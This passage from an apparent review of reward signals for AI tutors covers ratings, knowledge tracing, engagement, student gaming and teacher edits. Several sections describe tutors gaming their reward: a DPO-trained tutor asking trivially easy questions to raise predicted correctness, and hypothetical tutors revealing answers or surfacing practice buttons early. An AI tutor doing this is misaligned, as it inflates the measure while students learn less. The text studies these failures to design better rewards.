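Approval also has some value, since a student who dislikes a tutor may stop using it and so stop learning from it. Developers therefore have a reason to watch the ratings and investigate when they fall, but they don't have to train the tutor to maximize them. Uttl and colleagues make a similar distinction for human instructors. They consider it uncontroversial for professors to use student ratings as feedback on their own teaching, but object when universities use them as a measure of effectiveness to decide whom to hire or promote. To use ratings as feedback for an AI tutor, a teacher could read the replies that students marked down,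 work out what went wrong in each, and decide what the tutor should have written.

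## Answers, revisions and engagement as a reward

Students leave most replies unrated, but they nearly always do something after reading one. Lena typed 1/8, and another student might fix a line of code, ask for a second hint, pause for four minutes, start the practice exercises, or close the window and come back another day. A developer can therefore compute a reward for almost every turn, with or without a rating.

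The records are harder to interpret than to collect. Lena's answer of 1/8 may mean that she now understands what "half as far" requires, or that the tutor's question left her only one plausible operation to try.

### Estimating knowledge from answers

Developers of tutoring software have long handled this ambiguity with knowledge tracing. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and keeps a running estimate $p$ of the probability that she has. Besides a starting value for $p$, it needs three numbers per skill, which programs such as *pyBKT* (2021) fit to the answers of past students:

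- $T$, the chance of learning the skill at each step
- $G$, the chance of a correct guess without the skill
- $S$, the chance of a slip, a wrong answer despite having the skill

The formulas in *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) first revise $p$ in the light of the answer and then allow for learning:

$$p_{\text{right}} = \frac{p(1-S)}{p(1-S) + (1-p)G}, \qquad p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{pS}{pS + (1-p)(1-G)}, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')T$$

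Here $p'$ is whichever of the first two values applies. Suppose Lena starts at $p = 0.4$, with $T = 0.1$, $G = 0.2$ and $S = 0.1$ (all invented). Her answer of 3/4 lowers the estimate to 0.08, and the learning step raises it to 0.17. When she types 1/8, the estimate rises to 0.48, and the learning step raises it to 0.53. The chance that her next answer is right is $p(1-S) + (1-p)G$, which rises from 32% before the second answer to 57% after it.

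That jump is too big if the hint gave away most of the answer. A guess rate of 0.2 describes a student working alone. If 70% of students without the skill could reach 1/8 after such a hint, the same answer should raise the estimate only to 0.29. The Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs for schools, are stricter. They infer mastery from the student's success on the first try (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004, *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*), so Lena's correction would not count in her favour.

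In this basic model, students also never forget, so an estimate of 0.53 on Monday is still 0.53 three weeks later. *StanBKT* (2026) includes a parameter for the chance of forgetting.

Bayesian knowledge tracing uses only whether a student's answers are right or wrong. To reward one hint over another, a developer needs a predictor that takes the tutor's text as input.

### Training for a correct next answer

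Scarlatos and colleagues used such a predictor, LLMKT, to supply $y$ in the score $s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r$. Their data came from MathDial, a set of conversations about math word problems in which crowd workers played the tutor and GPT-3.5 played the student.

Each tutor turn had four candidate replies. The crowd worker wrote one, GPT-4o wrote another from a prompt that included the scoring criteria, and two small Llama models wrote the other two from a general instruction to act like a mathematics tutor. The smallest model was included mainly to supply poor replies, because DPO learns from the contrast between better and worse replies.

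LLMKT used the conversation up to each candidate to estimate the student's grasp of the skills involved and predict whether the next answer would be right. Given one turn that led to a correct answer and one that did not, it ranks the first higher about 76% of the time. GPT-4o then checked each candidate against six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it was accurate, pinpointed the mistake and withheld the final answer. It also gave an overall score from 1 to 10, which was rescaled to give $r$. The rubric was meant to keep the tutor from oversimplifying.

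This produced 9,662 preference pairs for training. Scarlatos and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then applied DPO. They tested it on 3,101 tutor turns from conversations kept out of training.

| Source of the reply | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Rubric mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
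| Llama, imitating crowd workers | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama, after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

GPT-4o was also prompted to write replies that would lead to correct answers, but training was far more effective than prompting. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on predicted correctness, from 0.75 to 1 removed the rubric altogether but brought no further gain in predicted correctness.

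The 0.65 is LLMKT's prediction of how often students would get the next answer right. No student, real or simulated, answered any of the new replies. LLMKT scored both the training pairs and the test, so the result shows that training raised the number it was designed to raise. LLMKT's own accuracy figure comes from conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student, and real children may respond differently.

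Scarlatos and colleagues asked two university students to rank replies by how likely each was to get a correct answer, at 50 points in 10 conversations. The DPO model had the best average rank, 1.75, compared with 2.12 for the crowd workers and 2.13 for GPT-4o, and the differences were statistically significant. But the two annotators barely agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 between them and averaged 0.08 between them and LLMKT. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.06 means that they put 53% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

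Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of the task and to many near-ties. The trained model still scores better on average, but there is little evidence that the reply with the higher $y$ on any particular turn is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

### When an easier question helps

The trained model scored higher mainly because it set smaller tasks. In one test conversation, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has to find her profit on 50 dozen. The student has worked out that each dozen brings in $60 and calls this the profit.

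The crowd worker replied that the $60 was not profit, because the strawberries had cost money, and told the student to try again. LLMKT predicted a 0.33 chance that the student would answer correctly after this reply. GPT-4o calculated the profit on half a dozen itself and asked for the total, and the predicted chance was 0.59. The DPO model asked what $50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted chance was 0.84.

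GPT-4o gave both of the last two replies a rubric mark of 10. If they had been training candidates, only predicted correctness would have separated them, and the 0.125 gap in $s$ would have been enough to make the division question the winner.

Dividing by 2 is valid because it gives the cost of the half dozen that Chloe sells for $30. But the student had confused income with profit, and could halve 50 without noticing that mistake. Asking whether Chloe keeps the whole $60 would address the mistake directly. A confused student is also more likely to get that question wrong, so it would probably receive a lower $y$. In another conversation, the trained model asked a more demanding question about how long a 200-gigabyte download takes at 2 gigabytes a minute, which requires the student to work out how the two quantities relate.

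Teachers call this kind of temporary support scaffolding. A smaller question is good scaffolding if it isolates the step that the student is missing and leaves the rest of the problem to the student. Nearly anyone can say whether Mo ran more or less than Jo, but that question exposed Lena's misreading and still left her to choose the operation. "What is 1/4 times 1/2?" is also easy, but in asking it the tutor has already chosen the operation, which is the choice the problem was meant to test. LLMKT might give both questions the same probability of a correct answer.

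The weakness is that the tutor chooses the question that determines its reward. A developer could instead base the reward on how much a reply raises the student's chance of solving a problem the tutor did not choose, such as the original one or a new one of the same kind. Another option is to subtract the success rate similar students would have without the tutor's help. If 95% of them can halve 50 anyway, a correct answer can add at most five percentage points.

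### One turn or a whole conversation

In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) gave a conversation a reward of +1 when the student solved the original problem and −1 if 20 turns passed without a solution. Earlier turns earned 0.

At each turn, a language model answered questions about the conversation so far, such as whether the student had just asked something or sounded positive. The answers condensed the conversation into 25 numbers, called the state. A small program used the state to choose one of four moves: instruct, encourage, refocus the student, or ask a question. A language model then wrote a reply to match.

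Training estimates a value $Q$ for each move in each state, using the rule that a move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move that follows:

$$Q(s_n, a_n) \approx r_n + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{n+1}, a)$$

Here $s_n$ is the state, $a_n$ the move and $r_n$ the reward at turn $n$. The discount $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes a quick solution worth more than a slow one. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a probing question leaves the student stuck, but in a state worth 0.6. The question is worth 0.54 even though it brings no immediate reward. Suppose the student instead answers an easy subproblem at once, but ends up in a state worth only 0.2. That subproblem is worth 0.18. Rewarding the tutor for the student's next answer would train it to choose the easy subproblem.

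In 300 test conversations, a simulated student reached the solution more often with the best version of this tutor than with a tutor that relied on a prompt alone. The trained tutor may have done better partly because it told the student more. Its prompt, unlike the comparison tutor's, did not forbid giving the solution, although its examples came from dialogues written under that rule.

All the training conversations were about one average-speed problem. On seven new problems, the trained tutor's lead over the prompted tutor was too small to distinguish from chance. The reward also covers only the conversation itself, so a student could count as a success and still be unable to solve a similar problem alone the next day.

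Whole-conversation rewards also need more data. A tutor that learns from the student's next answer gets a label at every turn, while Nam and colleagues' tutor got one label per conversation of up to 20 turns. They used 3,000 generated conversations and then added 2,500 more. It would be hard to collect that many from real sixth-graders working on one problem.

### Revisions and copied answers

In programming and writing, students respond to feedback by changing their work, so the developer can compare the work before and after. In the Berkeley course, students' ratings reflected little of the teaching quality that the researchers measured. Niousha and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge the students' edits, to compare how students responded to good and bad comments. Students could resubmit a program as often as they liked, and an automatic grader showed them which tests it failed.

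Comments that met the criteria for good teaching influenced more of what students did next. On most criteria, students applied good and bad comments correctly about equally often, but they were correct more often when the tutor gave the answer away. With the first tutor, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they used from comments that revealed the answer, against 50.9% from comments that withheld it. With the revised tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying.

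This compares comments that the tutors happened to write, so differences between problems or students could account for part of the gap. The 79.4% is a rough figure because the revised tutor revealed the answer in only 0.35% of its comments, or about 25.

Still, rewarding successful revisions would wrongly train a tutor to reveal answers. If revisions succeed 67.8% of the time after a revealed answer and 50.9% of the time after a hint, a developer could pair each revealed answer with a hint and keep the pairs in which only one led to a successful revision. The revealed answer would win about two-thirds of those pairs, so DPO would make revealed answers more likely. Whether students used a comment was a safer guide to its quality than whether using it led to a successful revision.

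### Time, turns and return visits

Measures of engagement are even easier to collect, but developers disagree about whether higher values are better. Chang and colleagues' adaptive tutor finished longer conversations in about three fewer turns, which they counted as a gain in efficiency. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) treats additional turns as a sign of engagement and makes them the largest component of its score. Either view can be right, because a student who needs 20 turns may be exploring a topic or may be lost.

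Time has the same problem, since a four-minute pause looks the same in the log whether the student is thinking about the problem or doing something else. Even knowing for certain that a student was off task would be of limited use. In the classrooms that Baker and colleagues observed, students spent 11% of their time chatting about other things, and how much they chatted had no significant relation to their test scores.

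Return visits depend partly on the academic calendar. Kobler and colleagues studied four optional university tools and found that students did much of their work with them in a single week. For one biochemistry tutor, 59.7% of the semester's use fell in one exam week. If the developer had released a new version just before that week, the rise in return visits would have made it look like an improvement even if it wasn't. Randomly assigning students to different versions over the same dates solves this problem, but it doesn't show why students come back.

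Moving on to practice looks like a better signal, because the student chooses to do more work and the exercises produce scores. Chang and colleagues measured this in their Dutch trial on a commercial tutoring platform.

### A live trial with Dutch students

The trial covered 656 conversations with 359 students in 13 subjects during March and April 2026. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned students to either the platform's usual prompt or the router, which updated daily. The router picked its highest-rated prompt 80% of the time. Otherwise it drew a prompt at random, favoring better-rated ones, to gather evidence about the alternatives.

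When the router used its preferred prompt, 19.1% of conversations led to practice on the same day, compared with 28.1% when it explored and 19.6% with the usual prompt. The 28.1% comes from only a small part of the data. Across all the router's conversations, the rate was 20.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate with the usual prompt (p = 0.76). Students in the exploration group got the smallest share of exercises right, 64.3% against 75.3% for the preferred prompt and 71.4% for the usual one, but these differences were not significant either.

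The reduction of three turns appeared only in conversations with at least five turns. Across all conversations, the difference was not significant (p = 0.63). The subset result is hard to interpret because length is both the selection criterion and the outcome.

Daily training changed how the tutor taught. After its simulated training, the router had favoured a prompt that has students explain the topic to the tutor. With real students, it moved to a supportive "Coach" prompt, which has the tutor praise progress and go step by step. Conversations with the Coach prompt scored 0.622 on the measure the router was trained to increase, against 0.558 for the explaining prompt. Over the whole trial, though, the router averaged 0.565 and the usual prompt 0.569.

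That measure depends as much on the student as on the teaching. Nine of its 14 features describe what the student did, such as answering at least two questions or sending more than three substantive messages. In simulation, motivated students averaged 0.733 and unmotivated ones 0.544, a gap about four times as wide as that between the router and the fixed prompts. Curiosity had a negative weight because human experts tended to give lower marks to the sample conversations in which the student showed it. Scores were higher in conversations that led to practice (0.599 against 0.560), but students who willingly answer a tutor's questions are probably also more willing to do exercises.

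The trial provided little evidence about learning because so few conversations led to exercises. Chang and colleagues compared the same students' exercises after their higher-scoring and lower-scoring conversations and found accuracies of 0.76 and 0.70, but there were only 56 data points and the difference was not significant. The students who practised had also chosen to do so, so their results may not hold for the others.

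A developer could try to fill this gap by directly rewarding the move to practice. On this platform, the tutor brings up the practice button and is instructed to do so once the student has shown enough understanding. A tutor trained on this reward could increase it by showing the button sooner.

### Gaming the system

Students were extracting answers from tutoring software long before chatbots. Baker and colleagues call this gaming the system, which means exploiting regularities in the software's help and feedback instead of thinking about the material. It has two main forms. In hint abuse, a student keeps clicking for help until the last hint gives the answer. In systematic guessing, the student enters 1, 2, 3 and so on, or ticks every box, until the software accepts an answer.

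Baker and colleagues measured how often 70 students aged about 12 to 14 gamed a Cognitive Tutor while learning to draw scatterplots. Two observers went through the class in a fixed order, watching each student for 20 seconds using peripheral vision. Gaming took up only 3% of the time, and 24% of the students did it at least once. Yet its frequency had a correlation of −0.38 with final test scores, about as strong as the correlation between prior knowledge and those scores (0.32). After controlling for prior knowledge and general achievement, the correlation with gaming was still −0.34.

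Gamers did know less at the start. The eight students who gamed most averaged 8% on the first test, so Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 students who had equally low scores but never gamed. After the lesson, the gamers scored 44% and the others 68%. With only eight gamers, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

Gaming may also be a symptom rather than the cause. Students who game may care more about finishing than learning, or may have given up on the hardest steps. The finding was also something of a by-product, since the study was originally meant to examine off-task behaviour in general, according to the retrospective *Gaming the System*.

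Later studies found gaming in other systems. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10–40% of students game the system at least some of the time. Observers cannot watch every student, so researchers train detectors to find signs of gaming in the logs, for instance a burst of rapid wrong answers or hint requests. *Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in ITS* notes that gaming harms some students but not others, and that machine learning can distinguish the two groups.

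Records of students gaming a tutor mislead training because they end in correct answers. When a student clicks through three hints and copies the answer from the fourth, a reward based on whether the next answer is correct would give the first three hints no credit and the fourth full credit.

Knowledge tracing is also vulnerable if the developer counts every attempt. With the numbers from Lena's example, a student who starts at 0.40, guesses wrong three times and then gets the right answer ends at 0.43, because the model counts each guess as a chance to learn. Measuring time on task doesn't help, since a student who is gaming is busy the whole time.

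A tutor can respond by withholding help. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes a tutor that detects when a student keeps typing "idk" (I don't know) and withholds the answer until the student makes an effort. Six human experts compared it with an ordinary chatbot tutor on 24 scenarios and preferred it in 132 of 144 judgements. They judged only dialogues, so the result does not show that students would learn more. Years earlier, Baker and colleagues warned that students could keep finding new ways around each redesign, and that obstacles could hinder students who were using the help properly.

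### Asking a chatbot for the answer

Students often don't need a trick to get explanations or solutions from a general chatbot. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that chatbots gave to 203 students in a university AI course. More than 95% explained the material or solved the problem outright. The amount of help in the replies was related to what students wrote next, but it added little to predictions of their scores on three later exams once Lee and Park accounted for prior achievement and other features of the dialogue. A reward based on students' next messages could therefore depend heavily on a difference that barely shows up in exam scores.

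Kobler and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the messages in 500 conversations. In a computer science course with an unrestricted assistant, 92% of conversations were mainly answer-seeking and 2% exploratory. With the four tools meant to guide students, the figures were 66.5% and 15.5%. The unrestricted assistant still scored slightly higher on engagement, at 0.713 against 0.692. The difference is tiny and the courses differed in many ways, but a developer training on engagement would have had no reason to prefer the guided tools.

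The same biochemistry students used two of those tools, one after the other. The first gave answers when students pressed for them. The second asked only guiding questions until the student showed understanding. Conversations with the second tutor averaged 14.5 messages, against 9.0 with the first, and students resisted its guidance about twice as much. A reward for longer conversations would therefore favour the second tutor, while a reward for cooperation would favour the first. The second tool was introduced later in the semester, so students may also have been more impatient by then.

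Detecting answer-seeking in open conversation is difficult. In a medical course whose tool was designed for practice with past exam questions, the automatic method flagged 72% of conversations as driven by assignments, while human readers flagged only 7%. Penalizing the conversations flagged by the automatic method would mostly punish legitimate exam revision.

Students can also take their questions elsewhere. In the small interview study *Relying on LLMs* (2026), four computer science students admitted that near a deadline they had copied quiz answers from a chatbot and never looked at them again. Two students said they would switch to another model if theirs refused to give answers. A tutor that withholds answers may lose such students, and a reward based on return visits would penalize it for that.

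Deleting gamed and answer-seeking conversations before training changes which students the tutor learns from. In Baker and colleagues' study, the eight students who gamed most often all scored 17% or lower on the first test. Without their records, the tutor would learn mostly from students who needed less help. A developer can instead keep the conversations, give no credit for a correct answer that follows a giveaway, and score the next problem the student attempts alone.

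## Teachers' choices and edits as a reward

When a student working alone fails the next problem, the developer learns that the tutor's help fell short, but not what the tutor should have written. Lena's teacher showed this by rewriting the hint. The teacher also knew what Lena could not, such as which misreading leads to 3/4 and whether a hint gives the operation away. Teachers make such judgements whenever they mark homework, so a developer who gives them draft comments can collect preference pairs as they grade.

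### How grading produces pairs

Woodrow and colleagues did this in their probability course, where teaching assistants could send a draft comment, edit it or write their own. Beside each student's answer, the assistant saw two drafts. One came from GPT-4o and the other from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which the researchers retrained with DPO after each assignment. (The drafts had no effect on grades.)

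GPT-4o first read each answer and listed its observations, and the tuned model worked from that list. The assistants' preferences therefore taught the tuned model how to respond to mistakes but not how to find them.

An edit yields two pairs. Suppose the software had offered Lena's teacher the drafts "Did Mo run more or less than Jo?" and "Multiply 1/4 by 1/2", and the teacher had changed the question to "Draw Jo's run as a bar. Is Mo's bar longer or shorter?" The dataset would then contain:

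- the edited question as the winner over the original question
- the edited question as the winner over the instruction to multiply

The teacher started from the original question because they preferred it to the instruction, but neither pair records that preference. At the start of training, DPO gives both pairs the same weight, so the original question, which needed one more sentence, counts as a loser just as much as the instruction, which gave the method away. A developer could recover the lost information by adding a third pair that ranks the original question above the instruction.

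### What the course staff preferred

The system ran in two offerings of the course, with 330 students and 15 assistants in one and 289 students and 13 assistants in the other. In round 1, the tuned model had been trained only to imitate past comments. From round 2 on, it had also been trained on preferences.

| Round | Assistant's own comment | Tuned model's draft | GPT-4o's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
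| 1 | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% |

(In round 4, a formatting bug hid the students' equations from both models.)

In the four rounds after preference training began, assistants chose the tuned model's drafts more often than GPT-4o's. The problems and graders changed from round to round, so training may not be the only cause. In three of the four rounds, assistants rejected both drafts more than half the time.

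A blind comparison gives clearer evidence. Ten current or former members of the course staff judged pairs of comments on three problems. They preferred the tuned model 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o 40.2% of the time, and found neither comment fit for students in the remaining 3% (p = 0.007). They also rated the tuned model's comments more insightful, giving them 3.13 out of 5, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o's. A version trained only to imitate past comments scored 2.82, so the gain seems to have come from training on preferences. Judges who chose the tuned model mentioned its specific and encouraging comments, while those who chose GPT-4o said it was clearer and that the tuned model was sometimes wordy.

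Woodrow and colleagues also had GPT-4o score comments against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tuned model scored highest on positive tone, at 0.99, compared with 0.93 for the teaching staff and 0.91 for GPT-4o. It scored lowest on suggesting improvements, at 0.16, compared with 0.32 for the staff and 0.23 for GPT-4o. All three scores may be low because the rubric was designed for incorrect solutions and a correct one may need no suggestion, but that doesn't explain why the tuned model came last. The staff's comments made the most suggestions and were preferred in many of the training pairs, but the tuned model did not learn to make suggestions as often.

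The judges came from the same course staff whose preferences had trained the model, so their verdict shows that the model learned what this staff liked. The study did not examine what students did with the comments or whether they learned more from them.

### Other uses of expert judgement

Harvard's introductory computer science course, CS50, used teachers' comparisons to find faults rather than compute a reward. Its chatbot, the CS50 Duck, had instructions not to write students' code, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues found blocks of code in 48% of its conversations (*Improving AI in CS50*). The team asked teaching fellows to compare two versions of its instructions on 50 real student questions and explain their choices. They then used this feedback to write 50 model conversations and fine-tuned a small GPT model to imitate them.

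In a second comparison, 72 fellows from Harvard and Yale chatted with different versions of the Duck. They preferred the fine-tuned version to the original about 60% of the time. A version with four example conversations in its prompt did almost as well, and the difference was too small to tell which of the two was better. A better prompt may therefore be enough for a course with only a few dozen good examples.

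*PERSA* takes imitation further by rewarding a model for sounding like one professor. Its dataset for the professor's course had 200 examples with the professor's comments on programs, and 70% of them were used for training. For one of the models, an automatic style score rose from 35% to 96%, though imitation alone had already raised it to 82%. Twelve instructors preferred the tuned model's feedback to the untuned model's in 84% of comparisons. The study doesn't report whether students fixed their programs more often, and a reward for resembling a professor is limited by the quality of that professor's feedback.

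Google trained LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model for teaching, to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer gives it. According to *LearnLM* (2024), the team chose this approach because schools and companies had told them that good tutoring varies too much between ages, subjects and cultures for a single definition. Each training conversation began with teaching instructions, and raters labelled the replies by how well they followed them. The team trained a reward model on these labels, and reinforcement learning on its scores worked much better than imitation alone. Judging whether a hint follows the instructions is easier than judging whether it is good teaching, but it leaves the quality of the teaching to whoever writes the instructions.

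The conversations themselves can also be too noisy for training. *TeachLM* (2025) notes that this was true of the data Google had earlier collected by paying people to pose as students.

Researchers often train reward models for tutoring on another model's judgements and use teachers only to check the result. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a mathematics tutor with simulated students, using a reward model that scores whole conversations on eight criteria, including accuracy, emotional support and whether the tutor gives answers away too early. Gemini-3-Pro supplied the reward model's 803,000 training labels. Two experienced teachers then compared 300 pairs of conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. The reward model matched their choices in 82.0% of pairs, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.1 and 50.7% for an earlier reward model built for tutoring.

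Agreement was 94.3% when one conversation was clearly better and 69.3% when the two were close. The lower figure probably matters more for training, because the reward model has to rank eight conversations between the same tutor and the same simulated student, so many of the differences will be small.

The reward model also scored the finished tutor, PEARL, above GPT-5.1, which teachers preferred. Its average scores were 92.9 for PEARL and 91.8 for GPT-5.1, but in blind comparisons teachers chose GPT-5.1 52% of the time and PEARL 38% of the time. Teachers did prefer PEARL to the model it started from, so training improved it, but the reward model's score overstated the improvement.

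### Tutors who approve or edit drafts

In some services, the model's messages reach students only through a human tutor. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* compares two randomized trials of this arrangement. Both trials found benefits for students, but neither tested whether the tutors' choices would make a good reward.

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a tool for tutors who teach mathematics by chat. When a student made a mistake, a tutor with access to the tool could click a button for help. The tool offered three possible replies, and the tutor could pick one, edit it, ask for new ones or ignore them all. The trial randomly gave some of the 783 tutors access to the tool and covered 4,136 sessions with about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 6.

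Pupils whose tutors had access to the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the "exit ticket", a short test of the lesson's topic. The gain was up to 9 points among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool were also 10 points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, according to Stanford SCALE.

Wang and colleagues planned to compare scores on a year-end test, but pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool, so they used the exit tickets instead, which measure performance soon after the help. The logs also contain no preference pairs. They include more than 2,000 clicks, about one for each session whose tutor had the tool, but don't separate requests for help from switches to another teaching strategy, so a developer could not tell from them which reply a tutor preferred.

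The other trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025), has much better records. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Eedi runs a mathematics platform whose multiple-choice questions link each wrong answer to a known misconception. When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly chose between a chat with a human tutor and a chat in which LearnLM drafted every message. In the LearnLM chats, one of the same 17 tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft. Pupils outside the tutoring group received a written hint.

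| Support after a wrong answer | Correct on the second try | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The next unit covers a new topic that builds on the last one, so the final column is a modest test of transfer. LearnLM led the human tutors there by 5.5 points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the team puts the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. Pupils reached the next unit without a planned delay, so the trial did not test retention. It also measured LearnLM and the supervising tutor together, so it cannot show how LearnLM would have done alone.

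### What an edit records

The supervising tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. The trial used these 926 changes to audit the model rather than to train it. They could also be turned into preference pairs, with the tutor's version as the winner, and the tutors' reasons for making them show what a model would learn from such pairs.

Pacing was the most common reason for the edits, accounting for 44.3% of them. LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor said it would try to "dig a little deeper" into a correct answer when the child just wanted to leave. The tutor could see the frustration building and cut the questioning short, which may have kept some pupils from giving up.

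All five interviewed tutors also praised LearnLM's questions, which are one plausible reason for the better results on the next unit. Training on the pacing edits would make the model ask fewer questions. Whether that would help or harm learning is unknown, because the platform never sent the original draft when a tutor had edited it. A developer could find out by randomly sampling harmless edits, sending the original draft in half of those cases, and comparing how the pupils do on the next unit. Pacing edits partly reflect the pupil's impatience, passed on by the tutor, so using them as a reward would share a weakness with the thumbs-up, which also favours replies that let the student finish sooner.

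Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or persona. Tutors liked to greet pupils they had helped before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. If a developer trained it on these greetings without adding that record to its input, it would learn to greet new pupils as if it had met them before. The same problem arises whenever a teacher uses knowledge that the model lacks, such as what the class did yesterday.

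The most frequent edits were one or two characters long, and nearly all of those removed or changed an emoji. LearnLM had used emojis because it had been instructed to use "a creative variety" of them. Deleting that instruction would solve the problem without any training. If a developer kept these trivial edits as pairs, each would count as much as one that corrected a mathematical error.

Approvals are harder to interpret than edits. A tutor who sends a draft unchanged may think it excellent, or may find it good enough while other pupils are waiting. In the trial, 82.4% of tutors chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature, so they had a reason to approve quickly. The draft is also the default, since a tutor who rejects it has to type something else. Stanford's assistants, who were grading homework and had two drafts to choose from, wrote their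 own comments far more often than Eedi's tutors changed a draft. The models and tasks also differed, but the contrast suggests that an approval rate doesn't measure the model alone.

Tutors in a hurry could also miss errors. When the supervising tutors later reviewed the edits, they found no harmful content and only five factual errors, which the LearnLM and Eedi team reports as 0.1% of all drafts. But this review covered the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved without noticing it. To measure how often tutors miss errors, a developer could ask other teachers to check a sample of approved messages, or add a few drafts with known mistakes during training sessions and count how many the tutors approve.

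### Do experts' ratings predict learning?

Even careful expert judgements make a good reward only if students learn more from the replies that experts prefer. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared AI tutors without knowing which was which. They praised tutors that broke a task into steps and criticized one that "simply gave the answers". These preferences fit the evidence that effortful practice helps retention, but a reply can look like good teaching to an expert without helping the student who receives it.

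In *LearnLM*, experts rated conversations on qualities such as active learning and curiosity, but the paper calls it "unclear" how well the results translate into better learning outcomes.

Observers' scores of live teaching offer some indirect evidence. The company that employed the Tutor CoPilot tutors had staff watch a random sample of each tutor's sessions and score them on a rubric. The tool helped pupils of low-scoring tutors the most, as one would expect if the scores identified weaker teaching, since those tutors had the most to gain from better suggestions. But this doesn't show that pupils of high-scoring tutors learn more. The scores also describe a tutor's average over many sessions, whereas a reward has to rank two replies to the same mistake. An observer could be right about which tutors are better overall and still be poor at ranking single hints.

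The Eedi trial is consistent with a link between experts' preferences and learning. Experts had preferred an earlier version of LearnLM to several rival models, and in the trial pupils did at least as well with a supervised LearnLM as with human tutors. But the trial did not include a model that experts liked less, so it could not show whether pupils learn more from the models experts prefer.

A developer could directly test whether experts prefer the tutors that help students learn more. Experts would rank two tutors, and the developer would randomly assign students to them and give everyone the same unaided exam some weeks later. With enough students, the developer could repeat this for single features, such as asking one more question after a correct answer, and learn which of the experts' preferences to include in the reward.

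### Disagreement and one teacher's habits

Experts also disagree with each other. When CS50's fellows compared the Duck's original instructions with a version that asked more leading questions, they split almost evenly on debugging, with 53% of choices overall favouring the original and 46% the questioning version. Fellows with at least two semesters on the staff leaned the other way, favouring the original in 46% of choices and the questioning version in 52%.

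Under the Bradley–Terry model, ignoring ties, a reward model trained on everyone's votes would score the original 0.14 points above the questions, while one trained only on the experienced fellows' votes would score it 0.12 points below. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the tutor in opposite directions depending on whom the course had recruited to vote. The experienced fellows may know better, or they may just be used to teaching without a chatbot. Liu and colleagues did not measure learning, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

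The comparison's format added to the disagreement. In this round, fellows saw only the first reply to each question, and one objected that it was impossible to choose the leading question without knowing what help would follow. Judging single replies therefore puts hints at a disadvantage, because much of their value comes in the next turn. For the second round, the researchers had fellows hold whole conversations with each version.

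Judgments of a tutor also depend on whether the judge took part in the conversation or only read it. In the LearnLM tests, teaching experts played the students, and other experts read the transcripts. The readers preferred LearnLM to the Gemini model Google built it on, but the experts who had played the students showed no substantial preference. Some of what looks like good teaching in a transcript may be less noticeable, or less welcome, to the person being taught.

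When only one teacher judges each reply, the developer can't see where teachers disagree. In the Stanford course, a single assistant graded each problem, and each assignment had two to four problems. At most four people therefore supplied the preferences for each update, and their habits shaped the drafts that all the graders saw on the next assignment. An assistant's dislike of diagrams would normally affect only the students that assistant grades, but a model trained on the assistant's choices can spread that bias to everyone, and colleagues who approve the model's drafts will then reinforce it in the next round's data.

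Woodrow and colleagues looked for a related effect by measuring how similar the comments were to one another. GPT-4o's comments were the most alike and the assistants' the most varied, with the tuned model's in between, but the differences were not statistically significant.

A developer can reduce these risks by limiting how many pairs come from any one person and by having several teachers judge some of the same replies, which shows where they disagree. Asking teachers to give a reason for each edit, even from a short menu, would also help because the reasons need different checks. A teacher can notice that a hint is mathematically wrong or gives the method away when a student with the misconception could not, and other teachers can check that judgement. If a teacher marks a hint as too slow or too cold, they are judging how this student will react, and only the student's later work can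 show whether they were right.

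## Later tests as a check and as a reward

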